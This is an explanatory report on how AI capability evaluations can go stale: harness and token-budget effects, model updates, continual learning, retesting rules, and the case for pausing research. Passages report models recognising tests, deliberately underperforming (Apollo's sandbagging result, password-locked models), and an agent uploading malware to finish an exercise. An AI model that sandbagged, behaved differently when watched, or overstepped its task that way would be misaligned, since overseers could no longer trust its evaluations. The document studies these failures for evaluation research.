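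The benchmark and company figures may measure human time differently. An estimate made inside OpenAI may assume a researcher who knows the project well, whereas METR times professionals who are new to it. This might make a tenfold difference, but Naam points out that his gap is larger than that. If the difference were the full tenfold, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would take METR's professionals 160 minutes, and the remaining gap would be about threefold.

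The agents and tasks also differ. The benchmark estimate is for a leading model, while OpenAI's average may include sessions with cheaper ones. METR's tasks are clearer than most real requests, and no researcher steps in partway, so a run that would have succeeded alone is never counted as a success with help. Selection, by contrast, probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. If researchers do the tasks they expect an agent to fail themselves, OpenAI's horizon is too long as an estimate for all of their work.

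The comparison is therefore weak evidence that METR has measured its own tasks wrongly, but much better evidence against using a benchmark horizon to plan real work. A manager who gave agents nine-hour research jobs and expected them to finish four out of five would probably find that they finished fewer.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Companies can also let outsiders examine their internal data. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's list of what it could see, quoted by thezvi, included benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, counts of code, spending on agents and staff surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests that it considered too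 sensitive and could redact anything in the published report.

METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR considered other evidence too and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

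METR's estimate depended partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that METR called them Models 2, 3 and 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, a public model. METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models. Published benchmarks may therefore trail a company's best models by months.

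Rodriguez explains in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the same scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Ord estimates that, without this jump, the rate of improvement is 1.4 times the old one. For example, if the index used to rise ten points a year and rose 19 in the latest year, but five of those points came from the jump, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted.

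Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with competitors' models than with Anthropic's own past, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to score, so it might exaggerate the improvement on messier work.

METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration and left AI's share open. Nobody can compare Anthropic with an otherwise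 identical company whose researchers work without AI, so AI's share is much harder to determine than whether the scores rose faster.

### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can still check the benchmark trend against public models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was persuaded by it. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%, or the analysis that led METR to see no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times during the investigation.

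Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed material and which findings depended on it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

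The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI helps it make two years of progress in one. In August its public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR, which had also read a private version, thought the public report understated it. The benchmark trend gave a range from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes two, so the trend alone could not show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said it has reached the threshold, in a filing for its stock-market listing. The company based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

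### What a company's own figures can establish

An AI company can see how its staff use its newest models, often before anyone else has access to them. It can use this data to show whether use is growing and which kinds of work the agents finish. If it keeps its tasks and grading method fixed, it can also measure improvement from one model to the next. But because the company decides what to measure and publish, its results are more convincing when outsiders can check at least a sample of them.

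Usage figures cannot establish how much faster the research is going, because there is no comparison group. They also may not apply to other workplaces. Axios notes that OpenAI's own use of Codex is meant to represent what people might do if cost, access and training were hardly an obstacle. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. That is the price a customer would pay, not what the researchers chose to spend from their own budgets. EconoTimes explains that spending can also rise because people switch to more expensive models or the agents behave differently.

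Staff estimates of their own productivity are not much better evidence. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model said that they were about 12 times as productive with it. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and individual speed-ups are not the same as a speed-up for the whole company. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in May, METR (2026) had criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey, citing its sample size and question framing. The developers in METR's first trial had also thought they were faster with AI when they were slower.

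### Counting code

Researchers can count what people produce instead of asking them, but some kinds of output are easier to count than others. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, part of the eightfold increase is just longer code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

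A count of code also leaves out the other work needed to get a product to its users. For example, the programmers at a software company might spend 30% of their time writing code and 70% deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks.

If writing code takes up a share $c$ of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part $k$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

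$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/k}$$

With $c$ at 30% and $k$ at 3, the result is 1.25, so the programmers would write code three times as fast but finish only a quarter more releases. Even an AI that wrote code instantly would raise the number of releases by only 43%.

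## Why one test of a model is not enough

A test result describes one version of a model, running in one harness with a fixed allowance of tokens. The result can go out of date when developers replace that version, or even if the model doesn't change, as users build better harnesses and tokens get cheaper.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. Players score higher for completing levels in few actions compared with typical human players.

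When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI built for its own models. These features keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense the history when it gets long (compaction).

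| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores used different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort. With the adapter, Astra scored higher at the "none" setting than at any setting in the Standard harness. Every adapter run also cost less than its Standard counterpart.

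OpenAI had already run into this problem with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra support the same conclusion.

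The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a customer with OpenAI's tools could get. Mixing scores from the two misrepresents progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

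These games may be an extreme case, because a player who forgets what the buttons do is nearly helpless. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of office-assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. One harness was a simple loop of thinking and acting, another made the model write a plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. GPT-5.5's score changed by only four to six points. The strongest Claude model gained the most on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two harnesses, which may account for part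 of these gaps.

A new model can even change what an old one can do. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote harnesses for weaker ones, and across 72 runs this brought the weaker models closer to the level of much stronger ones. The strong model worked out the structure of the task once, and the weaker model then followed the resulting procedure. A test of a small model may therefore go out of date because another company has released a model that writes better harnesses.

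Researchers don't fully know why some harnesses work better. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared several on ARC-AGI-3 and found that the higher a harness scored, the more it cost to run. The extra computation may have raised the scores, but the higher scores may also have raised the cost, because an agent that gets further in a game has more levels to use tokens on. Astra's cheaper and better runs show that a harness can also help by wasting less.

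### Gains after training

Before reasoning models existed, researchers had noticed how much they could add to a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such improvements on a common scale. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ reaches a certain score once it can use a web browser, and a model without a browser would need computation $C'$ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is then

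$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed ways to improve a model after its initial training. Most of them raised performance on some benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and several by more than a twentyfold increase would have. A model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much computation. The further training needed for such improvements typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Running the improved model sometimes cost a hundred times as much as before, and sometimes no more.

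Davidson and colleagues took these numbers from other people's papers and were not highly confident in any one of them. A gain of 20 in arithmetic also doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computation. Developers have since built many of these methods into their models, so adding them again would probably achieve less today. The paper's advice on safety does not depend on the exact figures. If cheap additions can raise a model's capability after release, a developer should leave a margin, which the paper calls a safety buffer, by putting safeguards in place before tests show that the model has reached a dangerous level.

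A newer way to raise a score is to let the model work longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per doubling |
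|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Scores on TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose almost as much per doubling of the token budget as scores on FrontierMath. TerminalBench's total gain seems small because its largest budget was only about a third above the usual one, and all six models were still improving at that budget. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly from model to model. More tokens hardly helped with the medical conversations in HealthBench.

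The study counted a run as a success if any of the submitted answers was right, even when the model had no way to identify which one. Like pass@k, this measure suits a user who can recognise a correct answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and nine without it.

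Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while most later ones kept improving. A test that keeps the same small budget may therefore underestimate each new model's ability by more than it did the previous model's.

AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare results over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. But the limited test does not measure a model's full capability, so a tester who wants to estimate that as well as the trend has to run two tests.

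### New versions under an old name

Developers also change the model itself, often without changing the name customers see. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as random guessing, since half the numbers were prime. The June version had stopped writing out any steps and called almost every number composite, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Over the same months, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 50% to 76%.

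Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused capability with behaviour. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called most of those prime too. They thought it had only appeared to check the divisors, and that the update had merely changed the answer it usually guessed.

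The later version of the paper, which reports the 84% and 51% figures, includes composite numbers and still finds a large drop. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, most of which have a small factor such as 2 or 3. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. The March version of the model may have spotted easy composites while guessing at the hard ones.

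Their main objection still stands, because a few failed prompts cannot show that the June version had lost the ability. The study's programming test had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as written and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, but the newer version had started adding text around the code, which could make an answer fail even if the code was right.

A customer may suffer either way. Suppose the council's software takes the first line of each summary as the recommendation, and an update makes the model begin with a friendly greeting. The model can still summarise the pool report as well as before, but the software now files the greeting as the recommendation. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that GPT-4 might do worse on some tasks even though most measurements had improved.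 For this reason, Ulurmak and Kurban want testers to tie every result to an exact version of a model.

An update can also add capability. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

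Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate on the first simulation doubled. If both versions had the same chance of success, a gap of three or more successes would still occur in about a quarter of comparisons. The second simulation is more informative because no model had completed it before. Someone who read only the April results would have thought the best models still couldn't complete it. Neither simulation had active defenders, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

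### Models that learn while people use them

Developers today train a model, freeze it, test it and release it. The frozen model may keep notes about a customer or look up documents, but its weights, the internal numbers set during training, stay the same until the next update. Test results therefore apply to the same model that the public uses.

With continual learning, a model's weights would keep changing as people used it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns whenever a programmer accepts or rejects its suggestions. Security researchers discuss methods of breaking into computer systems with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at breaking in. Other users complain when it refuses a request, usually with good reason, and it gradually learns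 to refuse less. After six months, the test report no longer describes the model accurately, even though nobody has attacked the model or decided to change it.

Frequent small tests could miss such a change. Suppose the assistant agrees to 2% of dangerous requests when it is released, and that rate grows by a tenth every week. After one week it is 2.2%. A tester who tries 1,000 requests each week could not distinguish that increase from chance, because the difference between two such samples has a standard error of about 0.6 points. After 26 weeks the rate would be 24%. The tester should therefore compare each week's results with those of the version that passed the original test, since comparing them with the previous week's may never reveal the increase.

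The Oxford article proposes limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, with a new test whenever it crosses a limit. It also warns that a model that learns all the time could learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. Testers could avoid this by copying the weights, testing the frozen copy and deleting it afterwards, but the model in use would have changed by the time they finished. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, compare the problem to testing a pupil in the middle of a course, when a single score is out of date before anybody reports it. They suggest estimating a path over time instead.

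The Oxford article said in January 2026 that continual learning had not yet arrived at scale in frontier models. Until it does, testers have a fixed model to test.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens a test's validity because the model might behave differently when nobody is testing it. An emissions test has the same weakness if the car's software can detect the test track.

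In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models how likely each was to be a test. If one item of each kind were drawn at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher probability 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Both people and models were better at recognising tests in which an agent carries out a task than tests in the form of a chat.

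The researchers asked the question outright, so the experiment does not show how often it would arise unprompted, or whether the answer would change what a model did next. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly say that claims about evaluation awareness need explicit conditions and scoring rules. The models also dated from early 2025, and stronger ones may recognise tests more often.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the result. Most benchmark questions look like exam questions, and a model that recognises one has no obvious reason to answer it wrongly. To look for an effect on behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic weakened the internal activity associated with recognising a test and reran some of its safety tests in September 2025. Bad behaviour became somewhat more common, but by Anthropic's account it mostly stayed at or below the level of earlier models. Recognising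 the tests had therefore made the model look better than it was, but not enough to change how it compared with earlier models. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the method works only for someone with access to the model's internals.

A model might deliberately do badly on a capability test. In 2024, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do this. After the model read in documents that a high score in arithmetic would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities, its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The documents supplied the motive, so the experiment shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but it doesn't show that models commonly do.

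Elicitation is the best answer to the problem of models hiding what they can do. In another study from 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability back without the password. These models hid the ability only because they had been trained to, so a more capable model with a plan of its own might be harder to catch. Still, a low score is much more convincing if it stays low after further training. Comparing test results with records of ordinary use may also reveal an ability that a model did not show in the test.

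### What the rules require

AI companies have written their own rules on when to test a model again, and the European Union has published a voluntary code for companies that want to show they comply with its AI Act. Several of these rules refer to effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. A developer that doubles its computation and makes each unit twice as useful has quadrupled its effective compute.

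| Rules and version | What calls for a new assessment | Regular interval | Earlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | release of a model significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report | a Risk Report every three to six months | 2023: every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months; 2024: a fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements |
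| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | a new frontier model; a major change in how people can use an existing one; an update with an unexpectedly large gain | none | 2023 draft: every doubling of effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | first release of a new frontier model; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | none in months | 2024: every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of further training |
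| EU code of practice, safety chapter (July 2025) | release; a change that seriously undermines the last assessment; lighter tests at points that the company sets itself | six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | – |

All three companies have loosened or dropped a numerical rule. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed elicitation. Its current interval applies to a report on the company's risks rather than to a prescribed round of tests for each model. OpenAI has dropped its rule about testing at every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind has replaced its three-month interval with a general promise to test regularly.

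There was a reasonable case for abandoning the numerical thresholds. Effective compute is difficult to calculate, and a threshold based on it captures little of the improvement from a better harness or a larger token budget. Many of the additions that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fourfold increase in training compute would, at a tiny fraction of the cost. A rule that counted only training runs would have missed these gains, which is why Anthropic and Google DeepMind originally also set a testing interval in months.

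The newer wording leaves more to the company's judgement, and part of it is circular, because a developer cannot know that an update has brought an unexpectedly large gain until somebody tests it. OpenAI's framework deals with this through automated tests that can be run often, with a closer investigation if the results call for one. That can work if the automated tests cover the right abilities, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework how large a gain has to be to count.

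The EU code is the most definite of the four on updates. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its last assessment, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. Such changes can include giving the model more tools or more computation at run time, so the rule can apply even if the weights stay the same. The six-monthly update has exceptions, for example if nothing relevant has changed or the company is about to release a more capable model.

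### When to test again

Testing a model constantly would be expensive. The 12 runs in ARC Prize's table cost about $360,000 in total, for one model on one benchmark. Ten attempts at one of AISI's simulated attacks can use a billion tokens. METR needs one to two weeks of staff time for each model and cannot cover every release.

Waiting for a test can also do harm. If an update stops a model from recommending dangerous doses of a medicine, its developer should not delay the update for two weeks while experts measure the model's skill at hacking. Tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Each use risks exposing secret questions, and a developer that sees the score after every small change can adjust the model to the test without reading the questions.

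Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a change when there is none, a tester who runs one every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year ($1-0.95^{52}$). The tester can require stronger evidence, but then each test will need more questions or miss more real changes.

Short tests can reduce most of these costs. An adaptive test chooses each question according to how the model did on the previous ones, as some university entrance exams do. Under the ability curve from the start of this account, the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly

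$$\text{SE}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the model answers question $i$ correctly and $a_i$ is how sharply that question separates strong models from weak ones. A question that the model has an even chance of answering contributes 0.25 to the sum if $a_i$ is 1, and one that it answers 98% of the time contributes 0.02. Thirty-one questions of the first kind give a standard error of 0.36, and 31 of the second kind give 1.28. Truong and colleagues report that on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 questions, 31 well-chosen ones were enough for a reliability of 95%.

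A short retest estimates overall ability and could easily miss one new skill, so it should also include a few of the hardest tasks that the previous version failed. For Mythos Preview, an average over easy hacking exercises would have shown little change because the model already solved nearly all of them, but a few attempts at the industrial simulation could have revealed the difference. It also makes sense to run the old and new versions side by side on the same questions in the same harness, and to reserve some secret tasks for full tests.

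The amount of testing can then follow the size of the change.

| Change | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new base model, or a large round of further training | full | any ability may have changed |
| Tools or access that let the model act in new ways | full, for the abilities they affect | earlier failures may have come from the lack of tools |
| A tenfold larger token budget, or a much better harness | full, on the hardest tasks | the old limit may have hidden capability |
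| A small update, a new standing instruction or more heavily compressed weights | short | behaviour may change even if capability does not |
| Six months without any change to the model | short, with the best current harness | other people's methods have improved |
| A surprising result in a short test, or a serious incident | full | the old result no longer supports a decision |
| A new price or a redesigned website | none | neither affects what the model does |

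The hard cases are in the middle of the table. A developer may call a round of training small because it used little computation, but Davidson and colleagues found that such training can have large effects. A short test before release would catch many of these mistakes, and a full test could follow within weeks if the update is urgent and the developer can still withdraw it. A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so the full test has to come first, with a wider margin for what other people may later add.

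## Would a halt in research leave safety testing behind?

Developers release models faster than testers can examine them, so testers are usually behind. Since 2023 some people have proposed that developers stop for a while. One argument against this is that a stop would hold up the tests as well:

1. Sound methods of testing take years to develop.
2. Researchers can develop them only if AI research continues and they have access to capable models.
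3. A halt to AI research would therefore stop work on the tests too.
4. When development resumed, the tests would not be ready.

If this is right, a halt called for the sake of safety could leave people less able to tell whether the next models are safe. Much depends on what the halt covers. A ban on training stronger models would still let testers check an answer key or time people on long tasks, but a ban on all AI research might not.

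### The 2023 letter and debate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories wanted developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not want all research to stop. They wanted developers to use the time to make existing systems safer and to agree on safety protocols, with independent experts checking that developers followed them. Research on testing would have continued under this proposal.

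*Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a debate later that year, reports that the organisers could find nobody to defend a six-month pause, although thousands of people had signed the letter. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. One participant, David Manheim, suggested an agency like the one that approves medicines in the United States. The agency would approve small systems with little scrutiny and test frontier models for dangerous abilities, for example by asking them to hack computers or copy themselves. Better testing would be one purpose of the pause, which could last until the agency existed. Manheim concluded from the debate that many opponents of a pause were arguing against something its supporters had not proposed.

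Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, made a claim that is easily confused with the argument about tests. According to *Pause For Thought*, she thought that alignment researchers, who try to get models to pursue what their developers intend, needed advanced models to experiment on. Before such models existed, she argued, people had theorized about AI without experiments, and their theories still confused the field. Daniel Filan replied that some of that work had pointed in the right direction.

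Her claim is about making models behave well, whereas the argument about tests is about finding out what they can do. A method for curing a model of deception has to be tried on a deceptive model, but checking a suspected mistake in an answer key takes a mathematician. The two claims overlap when testers are looking for behaviour that weaker models do not show.

### Do good tests take years?

Some historical evidence supports this step. Weidinger and colleagues note that the number of cars and fatal crashes on American roads had been rising for decades before a 1966 law led to a national safety agency. They also describe how a database of reported side effects revealed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, mostly in males aged 12 to 17, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage. Such effects are very hard to find before people use a product, so some tests can improve only after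 its release.

But car safety was held back by a lack of institutions, money and enforceable standards, not by a lack of faster cars. AI testing has similar shortages. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people and the system interact. They also report that running HELM, a Stanford collection of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the rest. More staff and a larger budget, rather than a stronger model, would help with both problems.

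### What test researchers have needed

Past advances in testing show how far the work depends on stronger models.

| Advance | What it needed | Possible during a halt to training stronger models? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 445 benchmark articles for validity | published papers and 29 experts | yes |
| Error bars and paired comparisons | scores that testers already had | yes |
| Reanalyses of METR's time horizons | METR's existing data | yes |
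| Audits of SWE-bench | existing tasks and people to check them | yes |
| New school mathematics problems to measure contamination | people to write them, and existing models | yes |
| Correction of FrontierMath | mathematicians, and AI that could find errors they had missed | partly |
| Week-long tasks | people to write and time them, and strong models to show which are too easy or open to cheating | partly |
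| Judge models | a model that could grade about as consistently as people, such as GPT-4 | only if such a model already exists |
| Studies of evaluation awareness | models that can recognise a test | only if such models already exist |

Researchers could mostly check whether a score was right using people, records and the models they had. They needed stronger models to study behaviour that earlier models had not shown, or to use a model as a new kind of instrument. These examples are not a random sample of test research, so the number of rows on each side means little.

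FrontierMath supports both sides. Mathematicians wrote its hardest tier well ahead of the models, but many of its mistakes were found only with AI's help. The mathematicians could have found more of them without AI, at greater expense.

A halt to training stronger models would therefore limit testers' knowledge of what to look for more than their ability to measure it. If training had paused for three years after GPT-4, testers could have corrected many answer keys and timed people on hundreds of long tasks. But they probably would not have thought to check whether an agent would upload malware to a public website to finish an exercise, as Claude Mythos 5 did in 2026.

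### A halt to all AI research

A ban on all AI research would stop the work in every row of the table. Even so, it would not necessarily leave the tests further behind, because the models would be waiting too. If a halt delays the tests by $\Delta_t$ months and the models by $\Delta_m$ months, the gap between them grows by

$$\Delta_t-\Delta_m$$

A two-year ban that set developers and testers back by two years each would leave the gap between them unchanged. Anyone who argues that a halt would leave testing further behind has to explain why developers could make up the lost time and testers could not.

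Cheaper computing is one such reason. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a contribution to the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett notes that the price of computation has historically halved every two to three years. If it halves every 30 months, developers could buy about 1.7 times as much computation for the same money after a two-year ban, but the tests would not have improved. Participants in the debate called this effect a compute overhang.

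Some people would want a total stop even if it ended safety testing. According to *Pause For Thought*, a total stop appeals to those who expect an AI to fool its examiners, or to be too dangerous to run even on a regulator's computer. If they are right, a better test would not make it safe to build the next model.

### A halt to training stronger models

There is a good case that a halt would help safety testing if it covered only the training of stronger models. Tests trail because models change so quickly, and a halt would give testers time to catch up. METR could examine every leading model instead of only those it has staff for. An eight-month trial, like the one in the biology laboratory, would still cover the best models when its results came out.

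Suppose a team needs 12 months to build a set of tasks, the hardest of which are 16 times as long as the best model can manage at the start. The set will stay useful until the models' task length has doubled four times. If the doubling time is $d$ months, and the models go through $g$ doublings before the set is ready, its useful life in months is

$$L=d\,(4-g)$$

At 3.6 months per doubling, the November figure for METR's tasks, the models go through 3.3 doublings during the team's 12 months of work, and the set lasts 2.4 months. If training stops for those 12 months, $g$ is zero and the set lasts 14.4 months. If developers recovered half of the missed progress as soon as they resumed, the set would last 8.4 months. If they recovered all of it, the set would last 2.4 months, the same as without a halt.

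So in this example the halt leaves the tests worse off only if the team works much more slowly without stronger models, or if developers resume with a jump larger than the progress they missed. When models improve gradually, each one gives testers an early look at what the next may do. Testers would lose that early look in a sudden jump, which the calculation ignores.

Research on training methods could continue under such a ban, which would make the jump larger. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites an estimate that in computer vision, better methods halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. Two years of that, combined with cheaper hardware, would multiply what a fixed budget could achieve by

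$$2^{24/30}\times2^{24/9}\approx1.74\times6.35\approx11$$

The estimate is uncertain and may not fit language models. But an elevenfold jump is nearly three times the fourfold rise in effective compute after which Anthropic's original policy called for new tests. Without the ban, developers would have made the same gains in smaller steps. The terms of a ban could also require smaller steps, since four increases of about 1.8 times each produce the same elevenfold rise and allow tests after each one.

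Better harnesses would also keep raising existing models' scores, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, so testers would still have to retest those models. In 2023, even some supporters of a worldwide pause were unsure whether banning only large training runs would help, because hardware and methods would keep improving and development might then restart extremely fast.

A ban also delays only the developers who obey it. *Pause For Thought* quotes Belrose's prediction that illegal laboratories would rent hardware in countries without a ban and care less about safety than legal ones. Secret developers would not invite outside evaluators in, so testers might no longer have access to the best models. Manheim was more hopeful about enforcement, citing arms treaties and the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals, though the debate convinced him that a full moratorium would be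 harder to get than he had thought. Governments could look for forbidden training runs by monitoring powerful chips, but this would get harder each year because training a model of a given ability would take fewer chips.

### A halt triggered by test results

Developers could also agree in advance to pause when a model fails certain tests. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of this. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign a collective agreement to pause. They might all hire the same auditor and all pause if any one model fails. Or the law might require them to run the tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities. In each version, they resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

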